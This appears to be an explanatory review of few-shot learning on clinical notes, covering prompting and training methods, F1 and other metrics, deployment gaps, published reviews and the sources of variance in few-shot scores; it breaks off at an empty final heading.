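# Few-shot results on medical text and how clinical systems perform in real use

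## Few-shot learning, clinical text and what deployment involves

Few-shot learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from a small number of labelled examples, meaning examples to which a person has attached an answer. Clinical text is the free text that staff write while caring for patients, such as progress notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Few-shot learning seems well suited to clinical text because hospitals hold enormous amounts of it and very little is labelled, but it is much less clear how well it works on real patients. In *Few-shot learning for medical text*, Ge, Guo and colleagues (2022) reviewed the published work, found that scores were typically low and highly variable, and concluded that "only speculative estimates" could be made of how the methods would perform in practice.

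### One task, five examples

A hospital palliative care team that wants to find every patient whose notes mention advanced cancer must first define the term. In *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018), clinicians labelled 1,610 discharge summaries for ten conditions, including advanced cancer. Their definition covered cancers with very high or imminent mortality (pancreas, oesophagus, stomach, bile duct, brain) and any mention of distant or multi-organ spread where doctors would consider palliative care, with a prognosis under six months. Of the summaries, 161 met this definition. Agreement between the clinicians was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So the reference labels, the answers against which researchers score a system, are somewhat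 uncertain even when experts work from a written definition.

Now a doctor labels five sentences (invented here):

- "Pancreatic ca, liver mets on CT, palliative consult placed": yes
- "Widely metastatic melanoma, family aware of prognosis": yes
- "No evidence of metastatic disease": no
- "Mother died of metastatic breast cancer": no
- "Prostate cancer 2009, treated, no recurrence": no

A few-shot system gets these five examples and has to sort the rest of the archive. A zero-shot system gets only an instruction, such as "say whether this sentence describes advanced cancer in the patient".

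Researchers usually test such systems with a K-shot N-way test, which has N categories and exactly K labelled examples of each, or N times K in all. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes this convention. The five sentences above don't fit it, since two are labelled "yes" and three "no". A 5-shot 2-way test would need ten sentences, five for each label.

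Papers do not all count shots the same way. In *Few-Shot Learning for Clinical Natural Language Processing Using Siamese Neural Networks*, Oniani, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2023) sorted sentences from hospital notes into four categories, and their 4-shot setting used sixteen examples. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) also has four categories, but its 4-shot setting uses one example of each, four in total. Comparing 4-shot scores from different papers therefore requires checking how many examples each used.

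### Training on the examples, or showing them

There are two broad families of method, and they do quite different things with the five sentences.

The older family of few-shot methods trains the model on the labelled examples. The most direct version is fine-tuning, which takes a model already trained on a large amount of general text and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) until its answers match the labels. This normally takes thousands of examples or more. With only five, the model can get every answer right by memorising coincidences, such as "CT" appearing only in the sentences labelled yes. This is called overfitting, and it is why Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) looked for a simpler method in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*.

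In a prototypical network, a neural network *f* turns each sentence into a point in a space where similar sentences should lie close together. The prototype of a category is then just the average of its examples:

c = (1/K) × [f(x₁) + … + f(x_K)]

A new sentence gets the label of the nearest prototype. The network has already learned *f* from other categories with plenty of labeled examples, so the five sentences are needed only to compute two averages.

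Meta-learning instead prepares the starting weights. Finn and colleagues' version rehearses on many small tasks. On each one it takes a step of ordinary training from the starting weights θ, using only the task's few examples:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L is the error on those examples and α is the step size. The method then measures the error of the adjusted model θ′ on fresh examples of the same task, and changes θ to reduce this second error. After enough rehearsal, a step or so on the advanced-cancer sentences should suffice. However, in medicine somebody has to supply the rehearsal tasks, and those need labels too.

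The second family keeps the model's weights unchanged and puts the examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives to a language model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this approach famous with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They typically showed it 10 to 100 worked examples, as many as would fit, followed by a new case to complete. They left open whether a model learns the task from these examples or recognises one it saw in training. Prompts have since come to use fewer examples. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, put the typical range at two to ten and used up to five for each concept.

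*Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) is an early demonstration of few-shot learning on clinical notes. In one illustration, the model sees a single worked example of listing the medications in a sentence, then gets a sentence about a patient who takes coumadin, a blood thinner, and is allergic to aspirin. It lists both drugs. This is correct as a list of the medications named in the sentence, but it would be dangerous to use it as a list of what the patient is taking. Agrawal and colleagues treated a drug's status (active, discontinued) as a separate task.

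Examples in a prompt seem mostly to convey local rules. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, a 2026 study of lymphoedema records, reports that instructions alone worked well for picking out relevant notes and summarising them. But the model's output didn't match what the researchers meant by some terms, including "surgery" and "compressive wraps", so they had to add examples or reword the prompt for those. "Advanced cancer" is a similar term, because this particular hospital counts every pancreatic cancer as advanced, and a model can't infer that from general oncology knowledge.

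Where labels are scarce, prompting has largely displaced training since about 2021. In a 2025 scoping review, *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology*, all six studies from 2019 to 2021 used fine-tuning, compared with 10 of 18 from 2022 to 2024. The number using prompt engineering rose from none to five. The available counts are small and cover all uses of language models, not only those with scarce labels, so they show the direction of the change better than its size.

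Fine-tuning is still common, though. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) covered 65 papers published up to the third quarter of 2024, of which 35 used fine-tuning and 17 relied on prompting. That split would make sense if most of the people who fine-tune have a lot of labels. In *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (2025), a fine-tuned model needed 420 labelled notes to overtake the best zero-shot prompt given to Llama 2, a model from 2023. A hospital with that many labelled notes has a choice between fine-tuning and prompting, but one with five does not really have that choice.

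### What makes clinical text hard

Clinicians write in a hurry, for colleagues who already know the context. Agrawal and colleagues point out that "pt" can mean patient, physical therapy, prothrombin time or posterior tibial. In the advanced-cancer task, "mets" can mean metastases or the units in which cardiologists record how much exercise a patient can manage. These ambiguities, along with misspellings and synonyms, make a simple word search unreliable.

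Negation is worse, because the search term is present but the meaning is reversed. "No evidence of metastatic disease" contains the phrase that the palliative care team is looking for. Mentions of past events and relatives' illnesses cause similar trouble. Software for clinical text therefore often attaches a status to each term it finds, so that researchers can discard the negated and historical ones. *Identifying encephalopathy in patients admitted to an intensive care unit* (2023) describes one such tool.

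*Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) describes discharge notes as long, inconsistently structured and full of copied or historical content. For example, Friday's note can still mention a suspected cancer that a scan ruled out on Tuesday, because someone pasted in text from Monday's note. In the paper's test set, only 1,771 of 15,591 sentences (11.36%) contained an action for someone to take after discharge.

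Each hospital also has its own templates, headings and stock phrases. A heading can change the correct answer, because "metastatic breast ca" refers to the patient under "Diagnoses" but to a relative under "Family history". A system that processes one sentence at a time misses this context. A model given five examples from one hospital can learn that hospital's habits along with the intended rule, and Gehrmann and colleagues noted that algorithms often transfer poorly between hospitals.

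More data would help with most of this, but privacy rules limit sharing. Labelling also needs people who can understand the notes, often doctors, and sometimes takes several rounds. Public collections are rare and come with restrictive licences. The best known is MIMIC-III, which contains de-identified records of more than 53,000 adult admissions to intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The MIMIC agreement did not allow Oniani and colleagues to use ChatGPT or GPT-4 on the notes, so they compared their method with GPT-2, a 2019 model. Sharing a trained model instead of the notes also poses a privacy risk, because a model can leak the text it learned from. Frydman-Gani and colleagues avoided this by training a version of their model on invented notes, which allowed them to release that version.

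### Precision, recall and F1

Nearly all the published evidence consists of a few scores. We can imagine two systems and 1,000 notes, 100 of which mention advanced cancer (the same one in ten that Gehrmann and colleagues' clinicians found).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer, flagged | 80 | 64 |
| Advanced cancer, missed | 20 | 36 |
| No advanced cancer, flagged | 40 | 12 |
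| No advanced cancer, not flagged | 860 | 888 |
| Precision | 80/120 = 0.67 | 64/76 = 0.84 |
| Recall | 80/100 = 0.80 | 64/100 = 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Precision is the share of flagged notes that are correct. Recall, which medical papers often call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the system flags. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

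System A's F1 is 2 × 0.667 × 0.8 / 1.467, or 0.73. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't get a good F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all notes a system gets right, is a poor guide here because a system that never flagged anything would score 90%.

The two systems have the same F1, but one misses 20 patients and raises 40 false alarms, while the other misses 36 and raises 12. That difference would matter a great deal to whoever runs the palliative care service.

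When a task has several categories, researchers must also choose between micro-F1, which pools all the items, and macro-F1, which averages the scores for each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones. Oniani and colleagues' 444 sentences include 245 about advanced lung disease and only 34 about advanced cancer. A system that labelled every sentence "lung disease" would get a micro-F1 of 0.55 but a macro-F1 of 0.18.

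### What deployment adds

Deployment means using a system's output in the care or administration of real patients, which involves several things that a test score doesn't measure.

Deployment requires a fixed decision threshold. Many systems give each note a score between 0 and 1 and flag the notes that score above a chosen cut-off. Researchers can try several cut-offs after the notes have been scored, but a hospital has to commit to one before the notes arrive. If a model is prompted to answer yes or no, the wording of the prompt acts as a less visible threshold, since "describes advanced cancer" and "may suggest advanced cancer" will produce different numbers of flags.

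The patients also differ in deployment, because research datasets are rarely a plain sample of the patients a hospital sees. Of Gehrmann and colleagues' 1,610 summaries, 728 came from patients with at least three intensive care visits within a year, because the team wanted to study frequent readmission. Every one of Oniani and colleagues' sentences belongs to one of the four disease categories, so their system never had to output "none of these", which is the right answer for most sentences in a real note. A live system has to handle all patients, and its precision will shift when the condition becomes more or less common, even if the system itself stays the same.

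Staff then have to read the output and act on it. A nurse who gets forty false alarms may stop opening the messages, which makes the system useless however high its recall was in testing. Or the nurse may trust the list so completely that nobody looks for the patients it missed.

Some errors do more harm than others. A false alarm might waste two minutes of reading, or lead to a frightening phone call if nobody checks first. A miss might mean that a dying patient is never offered palliative care. F1 doesn't measure these consequences, which is a good reason to distrust any single pass mark. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* (2026) notes that no universal F1 threshold for clinical deployment exists, although earlier studies had treated 0.80 to 0.84 as acceptable for similar tasks.

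Researchers have several kinds of study for closing the gap between a score and a ward, and they run roughly in this order:

1. In a benchmark, researchers score a system on a fixed set of labelled text that they already hold.
2. External validation tests the finished system on data from a place or period that played no part in building it.
3. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the system on live data but hides the output from staff.
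4. A randomised trial leaves it to chance which patients, clinicians or wards get the system, and compares what happens to them.
5. Monitoring means that the hospital keeps checking the system's output and its effects for as long as the system is in use.

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review from September 2026, looked at 35 studies that adapted language models for clinical decisions. Twenty-two were benchmark studies run entirely on a computer. Four were prospective, and all four were proofs of concept.

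## Reviews of published results

Ge and colleagues released two versions of their review. For the first, an April 2022 preprint, they searched for work published between January 2016 and August 2021, screened 1,700 records, read 46 papers in full and kept 31. For the second, published in a journal in 2023, they extended the search to October 2022 and included 51 papers. The scores below all come from the preprint.

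Nine of the 31 studies reported accuracy, which ranged from 67.4% to 96%. Seventeen reported F1 scores, which ranged from 31.8% to 95.7%, with a median of 68.6%.

A hospital can't use the median F1 of about 69% to predict how well a few-shot system would find dying patients in its notes, because the median combines results from very different tasks. Thirteen studies extracted concepts or named entities, ten sorted text into categories, and the other eight did things like translating medical text, summarising it, or predicting how tumours respond to drugs. The studies also count tweets about health care reform and Covid-19 rumours from the Chinese social network Weibo as medical text.

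### Good methods or easy datasets

Even within one kind of task, Ge and colleagues could rarely tell whether a high score came from a good method or an easy dataset.

The results are hard to compare partly because the studies defined "few" differently. Twelve of the 31 studies used settings of 1, 5 or 10 shots, but six used a percentage of a larger dataset, such as 25% or 50%. Chalkidis and colleagues used up to 50 examples in their few-shot setting, while Rios and Kavuluru used at most five. If the first method scores higher, that might only be because it had ten times as many examples.

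Ge and colleagues found that most papers with good results either didn't report how many training examples they used or used a lot, sometimes hundreds. This made the best scores the hardest to interpret. A system trained on 300 labelled notes might be very useful, but its score is little evidence of how well it would perform if trained on five.

Some of the papers with high F1 scores tested on several kinds of text and published only a pooled result. If a method scores 90% on restaurant reviews and 50% on discharge summaries, its average is 70%, but a hospital would care only about the 50%.

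The studies shared few datasets, which makes it hard to rank their methods against each other. The most popular dataset, MIMIC-III, appeared in only seven of the 31 studies, and even teams that use it can choose different notes and labels. Only three studies created a new dataset, and only two set out to compare several few-shot methods under the same conditions.

When researchers ran the same method under the same settings on medical and non-medical text, the medical scores were worse, and this finding holds despite the problems above. Because the comparison keeps the method and the number of examples constant, it is much stronger evidence than any comparison between papers. It suggests that a vendor's results on general text will tend to overstate how well a system will work on hospital notes.

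Ge and colleagues concluded that typical performance was not yet good enough for real-world use. They set no standard for "good enough", so this is more a reasonable default than a finding. It is reasonable because anyone who wants to use a system on patients should have to show that it performs well enough, and none of the 31 studies came close to showing that.

### Reconstructed datasets

Researchers who study scarce labels mostly simulate the scarcity by drawing a few examples from a large labelled dataset and hiding the rest from the system. Ge and colleagues call this reconstructing a dataset. In the body of their preprint, 19 of the 31 studies (61%) did this, although the abstract gives 21 (68%). The body's count is probably right, since it also lists 12 studies that did not reconstruct a dataset, which brings the total to 31. The journal version gives 32 of 51 studies, which is 63%,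 although its abstract reports this as 61%.

Reconstruction takes little effort and lets researchers repeat an experiment with different examples. Ge and colleagues object to the K-shot N-way design that usually comes with it, because real medical data almost never contain the same number of examples of every category.

In the advanced-cancer task, about one discharge summary in ten mentioned advanced cancer, so a doctor labelling summaries as they come would read about 50 to find five positive ones, and would also have 45 negative ones. A 5-shot 2-way test gives the system five of each, so it understates the labelling work (10 labels instead of 50) and leaves out 40 negative examples that the doctor would have. For a condition found in one summary in a hundred, the doctor would have to read about 500 to find five positive ones.

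K-shot designs often balance the test cases too, which raises the score. System A, from the earlier table, had a precision of 67% and an F1 of 73% when one note in ten mentioned advanced cancer. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative notes, it would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 87%.

Notes that carry several labels make it hard to draw the same number of examples for each condition. A patient can have advanced cancer, depression and chronic pain, so a note drawn as the fifth example of one condition may also be the sixth example of another. Researchers then have to drop some notes or accept unequal numbers, and they don't always explain which they did. They also tend to draw examples at random without publishing the list, so another team can't repeat the comparison on the same notes.

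Ge and colleagues wanted datasets that contain naturally rare categories and match real-life proportions. Five of the 31 studies came fairly close by using existing datasets with very uneven category sizes and focusing on the uncommon categories. Building new datasets of this kind is slow. *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models* (2026) states that it is still difficult to build large labelled datasets that generalize across diseases and institutions.

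### What has changed since

Both versions of the review predate today's language models. The journal version's search ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The preprint found only one text classification study that used BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that was already standard elsewhere. The preprint's median F1 is therefore a poor guide to what a current model can do with five examples.

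In *Advanced Sparse Concept Detection and Recognition in Biomedical Texts Via Few-Shot Learning*, Ge (2024) tested several methods of named entity recognition on MIMIC-III with five shots. BERT had an F1 close to zero. A method that generated variations of the examples and matched new text to the nearest one reached 19.69%. Adding synthetic examples, made with a language model and a medical vocabulary, raised its F1 to 58.68%. Prompting a large language model directly reached 76.24%.

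These are big gains on one dataset, and they make it hard to argue that the preprint's scores describe current performance. However, the last method chooses different examples for each new piece of text. Methods like this normally choose from a larger labelled pool, so a "5-shot" prompt can depend on many more than five labels. The objections to reconstructed datasets apply to a language model as they did to BERT.

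### Checking a study from 2026

In *Diagnosis of sleep-disordered breathing using few-shot learning*, Jiao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify patients with conditions such as sleep apnoea, using 445 records from a Chinese hospital and 500 English-language records from the data-sharing website Kaggle. Their method, SDB-FL, trains a language model to fill in a blank in a sentence about the patient's condition, then translates words such as "severe" or "normal" into a diagnosis. They compared it with eight other methods at 20, 25 and 30 examples per category.

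On paper, this is a clear improvement. Jiao and colleagues state the number of examples, describe three runs per setting with different random samples, and report precision, recall and F1 with standard deviations. They also publish confusion matrices, which count the right and wrong answers for each category. With 30 shots on the Chinese records, SDB-FL had an accuracy of 95.79% and an F1 of 90.18%.

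Unfortunately, many of the numbers can't all be right. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it can never exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall:

F1 ≤ (precision + recall) / 2

Jiao and colleagues report macro-averages, so each figure is an average over the two categories and then over three runs. For each category in each run, F1 is at most the mean of precision and recall. Averaging preserves this limit, so a macro-F1 can never be higher than the mean of the macro-precision and macro-recall reported beside it.

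| Method and setting | Precision | Recall | Highest possible F1 | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Chinese, 30-shot | 68.73 | 70.54 | 69.64 | 77.31 |
| LLaMA, English, 30-shot | 60.75 | 60.94 | 60.85 | 66.05 |
| P-Tuning, English, 25-shot | 73.25 | 71.39 | 72.32 | 79.53 |
| SDB-FL, Chinese, 25-shot | 86.52 | 80.95 | 83.74 | 88.55 |
| SDB-FL, English, 25-shot | 77.84 | 71.36 | 74.60 | 77.34 |
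| SDB-FL, Chinese, 30-shot | 89.03 | 91.42 | 90.23 | 90.18 |

LLaMA is a general language model from Meta, and P-Tuning is another way of adapting a model with few examples. Of the 54 F1 scores in the full results, 17 are above the limit, including two of the six for SDB-FL. All 17 exceed it by more than a quarter of a percentage point, so rounding can't explain the difference.

The headline 30-shot result passes this test but has a different problem. Its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all match those of a single confusion matrix with 119 patients, to within about a hundredth of a point. An average over three runs would match one run this closely only if the runs gave practically identical results. Yet Jiao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.12 for the accuracy. With 119 test patients, one extra correct answer changes the accuracy by 0.84 points, so the smallest nonzero standard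 deviation over three runs is about 0.4. The row most likely describes one run.

The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent. The Chinese dataset has 53 patients without the condition, and 14 of them are in the test set, which leaves 39. Jiao and colleagues describe drawing equal numbers from each category for training, then a validation set of the same size for choosing settings. This requires 40 patients without the condition at 20 shots and 60 at 30 shots.

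A smaller oddity is that the accuracy of BioMistral, a medical language model that received no examples, went from 78.24% to 75.26% to 80.35% on the Chinese records as the number of shots rose from 20 to 30, although the shots should have made no difference. On the English records, SDB-FL's 30-shot accuracy of 75.17% means 112 correct answers out of 149, compared with 110 for answering "yes" for every patient. SDB-FL correctly identified 30 of the 39 patients without the condition, whereas always answering "yes" would have identified none, but it also missed 28 patients who had it.

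The inputs may matter more to a hospital than the arithmetic. The "text" is mostly measurements and other fields from the record, written as names followed by values, so it isn't really clinical text. Jiao and colleagues state that they removed sleep-monitoring measurements to avoid giving away the diagnosis, but elsewhere they list among the inputs the oxygen desaturation index, which counts how often a patient's blood oxygen drops during sleep. If that index stayed in, the system was given something close to the diagnosis.

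F1 also depended heavily on the choice of label words. With 30 shots on the Chinese records, it ranged from 51% to 90% across six sets of words, and the headline score came from the best set.

None of this shows that SDB-FL doesn't work, and copying mistakes could explain some of it, but the 90% figure is too unreliable to plan a service around. One paper can't represent a whole field, but this one shows that a results table can contain everything Ge and colleagues asked for and still be unreliable. It also shows that readers can discover this with a calculator when a paper reports precision, recall and a confusion matrix. Most older studies of named entity recognition relied mainly on F1, so readers have nothing to check it against.

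### Exam scores and clinical tasks

The published evidence on large language models has a different weakness in that so much of it comes from exams. The best-known test is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 96% on it.

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) tested whether benchmark scores predict performance on clinical tasks. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies, then compared how the models ranked on MedQA with how they ranked on each clinical task. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. MedQA predicted clinical performance better than any of the other 14 benchmarks they tried, but its average correlation with other medical benchmarks was higher, at 0.81.

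That makes exam scores sound moderately useful. However, much of the "clinical" side also consisted of questions written for testing:

| Source of the clinical evaluation | Evaluations | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical vignettes (written case descriptions) | 271 | 0.54 |
| Quizzes | 160 | 0.66 |
| Board examinations | 114 | 0.76 |
| Frequently asked questions | 74 | 0.58 |
| Other | 83 | 0.36 |

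Vignettes, quizzes and board exams make up 545 of the 702 evaluations, or 78%. Some vignettes drew on real patients, but others came from published case reports or from a language model. Two-thirds of all the evaluations used multiple-choice questions. MedQA scores correlate most strongly with board exam results, as expected, because MedQA is itself an exam. The overall correlation of 0.59 probably overstates how well MedQA would predict performance on a ward.

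For few-shot systems that read notes, the most relevant result is for information extraction, where the model has to pull specific facts out of a text. The correlation between exam scores and performance on these tasks was only 0.28, across 13 tasks. A hospital that chose a model for this job by its exam score would do only a little better than choosing at random.

Even the 0.28 correlation is uncertain, because Kim and Yoon had an average of only 3.6 models per task, and with three models a rank correlation can take only four values (−1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1). They also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because nobody had published them. When a study had tested a model in several ways, they preferred the simplest, usually a zero-shot prompt, so their data provide little evidence about the effect of adding examples. A rank correlation also measures only the order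 of the models, so it could be perfect even if every model were too inaccurate to use.

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks and classes 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. The paper concludes that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

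Models plausibly do worse on clinical tasks than on medical exams, but the size of the gap depends on which results are compared. The review's own detailed table lists GPT-4 at 78.6% on MedQA and 72.4% on a set of Indian entrance exams, and lists 69.2% as the best score on a Spanish licensing exam. On MedAgentBench, where a model carries out tasks in a simulated hospital record system, Claude 3.5 completed 69.67% of them, so there is no gap if the comparison is with the Spanish exam.

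The comparison also mixes different models and different kinds of score. One practice benchmark measures the share of correct diagnoses, another the share of completed tasks, and a third awards points against criteria written by doctors. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that these aren't directly comparable. They also class a set of questions from the Swedish medical licensing exam among the practice benchmarks, which is questionable.

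Some of the practice tests may be harder. On DiagnosisArena, which uses difficult cases from medical journals, the best model got 45.82% right, while practising physicians averaged 20%. A model that scores 46% there could still be better at diagnosis than most doctors, at least on rare and puzzling cases written up for publication.

Gong and colleagues cite a result that is probably better evidence, because the task stays much the same while the format changes. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when models read a written case to 62.7% when they had to get the information by talking with the patient. That is still a drop of 19 points, but it is less than half the 39-to-45-point gap the review reports between knowledge and practice.

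### How few studies use real patient data

The most basic gap in the evidence concerns where the data come from. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, reviewed how researchers had been evaluating these models. According to the summary in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, they covered 519 studies, and only 5% used data from real patient care. That would be about 26 studies. Some 4.6% considered deployment, and 1.2% examined calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. (Gong and colleagues attach the same 5% to a review of 761 studies, so anyone quoting the figure should check the number beside it.)

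This finding covers language models in health care generally. Few-shot studies of clinical text may well do better, since many use the real notes in MIMIC-III. But old notes from one hospital still differ greatly from future notes at another.

The share of studies that use real patient data varies by field. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 review, found that 45 of 187 studies (24.1%) used such data, which could include images and examination results. Another 48 didn't give enough detail for the reviewers to tell. The 5% figure covers all of medicine, so the difference between it and the 24% for ophthalmology doesn't show progress over time.

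Many of the evaluations are also small. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* reviews 142 studies from the first nine months of 2023. Of the studies in which medical professionals judged the answers, 64.3% used 50 or fewer queries. Of those that used exam questions, 24.2% repeated their measurements. Newer work still leans towards question answering. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* is a 2026 review of 157 studies of models that look up documents before they answer. Of these studies, 89 (56.7%) involved clinical question answering. BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text, is one attempt to address this imbalance.

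A reviewer can count these gaps, but if a paper doesn't give the number of training examples, careful reading won't recover it. Reviewers also depend on what people publish. A hospital that tried a five-example prompt on its own notes, got poor results and dropped the idea will probably never write a paper about it, so published scores are likely to be somewhat too high.

Gong and colleagues' search ended in August 2025 and Kim and Yoon's in January 2025, so neither covers the models that a hospital would buy now. Newer models will usually do better on the same test, so these reviews probably understate current scores. Without a prediction interval and some allowance for sampling error, the spread of scores across old papers can't show how much better newer models would do on a particular hospital's notes.

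Reviews of test scores do not report whether staff used a system's output or whether it helped any patient.

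## Statistical reasons why a few-shot score may mislead

A published F1 of 69% depends on the examples in the prompt, the notes in the test set and, usually, the single hospital they came from. Another team could repeat the study carefully and get 60% or 78%. Chance can move a score in either direction, but other causes mostly raise it. A hospital can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

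### Where the variation comes from

Suppose researchers test a few-shot method for finding advanced cancer at H hospitals. At each one they make D separate draws of labelled examples, put each draw in a random order and score the result on the same n test notes. Five things then move the score:

- the hospital, with its own patients and writing habits
- which examples the researchers drew
- the order of the examples
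- the random seed, a number that starts a computer's random choices, such as a network's initial weights or the words a language model samples
- which notes landed in the test set

If these act independently, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average score is

Var = σ²(hospital)/H + [σ²(examples) + σ²(order) + σ²(seed)]/(H × D) + σ²(case)/(H × n)

The last σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, which is p(1 − p) for a system with accuracy p. Each term shrinks only when researchers collect more of whatever it is divided by, so a larger test set does not reduce the error from an unlucky draw of few-shot examples.

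To illustrate with invented figures, accuracy might be about 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between hospitals, 5 for the choice of examples, 4 for their order and 2 for the seed.

| Design | Standard deviation of the average score, in points |
|---|---|
| One hospital, one draw, 400 notes | 12.3 |
| One hospital, ten draws, 400 notes | 10.5 |
| One hospital, one draw, 4,000 notes | 12.1 |
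| Ten hospitals, one draw and 400 notes at each | 3.9 |

The last two designs both need 4,000 labelled test notes. Taking them all from one hospital barely reduces the error, while spreading them over ten hospitals cuts it by more than two-thirds.

However, an average over ten hospitals describes the method rather than the one prompt a hospital installs, which has one set of examples in one order. If the hospital tests that prompt on its own notes, the hospital, the examples and the order are fixed and no longer add error. The remaining error comes mostly from which notes it happened to test, which contributes about 2.3 points with 400 notes. This is a strong statistical argument for local testing, because it removes the largest term in the formula.

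*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, where a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from having only a sample of the possible questions. Running the model again on the same notes averages out only the prediction noise, so the score still depends on which notes were sampled.

Models can get the same score on two tasks but make different mixes of random and consistent errors. *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards institute (NIST, 2026), describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but found some questions much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, their answers to the same question varied more, but the questions were closer in difficulty.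 A hospital could improve a system of the second kind by running it several times and taking the majority answer, but this wouldn't help a system that consistently misreads "mets".

Most measurements of how the choice and order of examples affect scores come from general text. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, varying one while holding the other fixed. The average standard deviation was 2.25 points when the examples changed and 1.97 when their order changed.

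Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, found that prompted models were not consistently sensitive to order, but they counted a factor as important only if it contributed at least as much variation as all the other factors combined. Order can matter about as much as the choice of examples and still fail that test. They also found that the factors interact. For example, the choice of examples mattered less when the prompt contained more of them. The sum above is therefore an approximation.

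Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds variance terms for prompt wording and, when a language model marks the answers, for the choice of that model. In a safety benchmark marked by three language models, the choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the variance. In a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, differences between the questions accounted for about 80%, and the terms involving prompt wording for only 2.7%.

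Sorting notes and checking the results against doctors' labels is more like the exam, while having a model grade summaries of notes is more like the safety benchmark. In the second case, adding more notes can make the usual error bars more misleading, because they narrow as the test grows while the error from choosing one particular grading model stays the same size.

### How many draws are enough

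Oniani and colleagues classified hospital sentences using a Siamese network, which passes two texts through the same network and measures how similar the outputs are. A new sentence gets the category whose examples it resembles most on average. Because small samples make scores unstable, the researchers repeated each experiment with three random draws and averaged the results, but they didn't report how much the draws differed.

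One model had an F score of 0.17 with 4 examples per category, 0.53 with 8 and 0.36 with 16. Doubling the examples from 8 to 16 is unlikely to have made the method that much worse. This version trains an extra layer on half of the examples, so which examples were drawn and the random seed could both have large effects. Without the individual results, readers can't tell whether 0.53 was lucky, 0.36 was unlucky, or both.

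Averaging three draws does little to make a score reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.5 standard deviations either way, partly because three results give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the interval would be the average plus or minus 12 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods in the study.

The comparison with GPT-2 has only one run, because a person had to match each of GPT-2's free-text answers to a category. GPT-2 had the same F score, 0.42, at all three settings. The prompt template that Oniani and colleagues print has no place for worked examples. If GPT-2 was given none, the "few-shot" baseline was zero-shot, which would explain why the score did not change.

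Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) had already given advice on this problem in *FLEX* when the study appeared. They built a benchmark for few-shot methods and worked out how large it had to be. Their unit is an episode, one draw of training examples with its own test set. They simulated thousands of evaluations with a known true accuracy and counted how often the 95% interval contained it.

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true score 95% of the time. Bragg and colleagues needed more than 60 episodes to come within one percentage point of that rate, however much computing time they allowed. Earlier studies had often used one, five or ten episodes, while one benchmark used 1,000, which takes a great deal of computing time for methods that retrain a model for each episode. Bragg and colleagues settled on 90 episodes with about 470 test examples each, because adding processor time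 brought diminishing returns. Going from 36 to 48 hours narrowed the intervals by 13%, but the next 12 hours narrowed them by only 9%.

FLEX varies the number of examples per category between one and five, even within the same episode. It provides no extra labelled data for tuning, and researchers are meant to report standard deviations and individual results. These rules address several of Ge and colleagues' complaints about K-shot N-way designs. But the 20 datasets contain general text, such as news and product reviews, and the test sets are still balanced across categories.

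Cost used to be the main reason for testing a few-shot method with only a few sets of examples, but language models are now cheap to run. A method that needs no retraining can be tested with 60 sets in an afternoon, if the hospital has enough labelled notes to draw them from. A hospital with only five labelled notes can test them in different orders, but it can't measure how the score would change with five other notes.

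### Testing on 18 sentences

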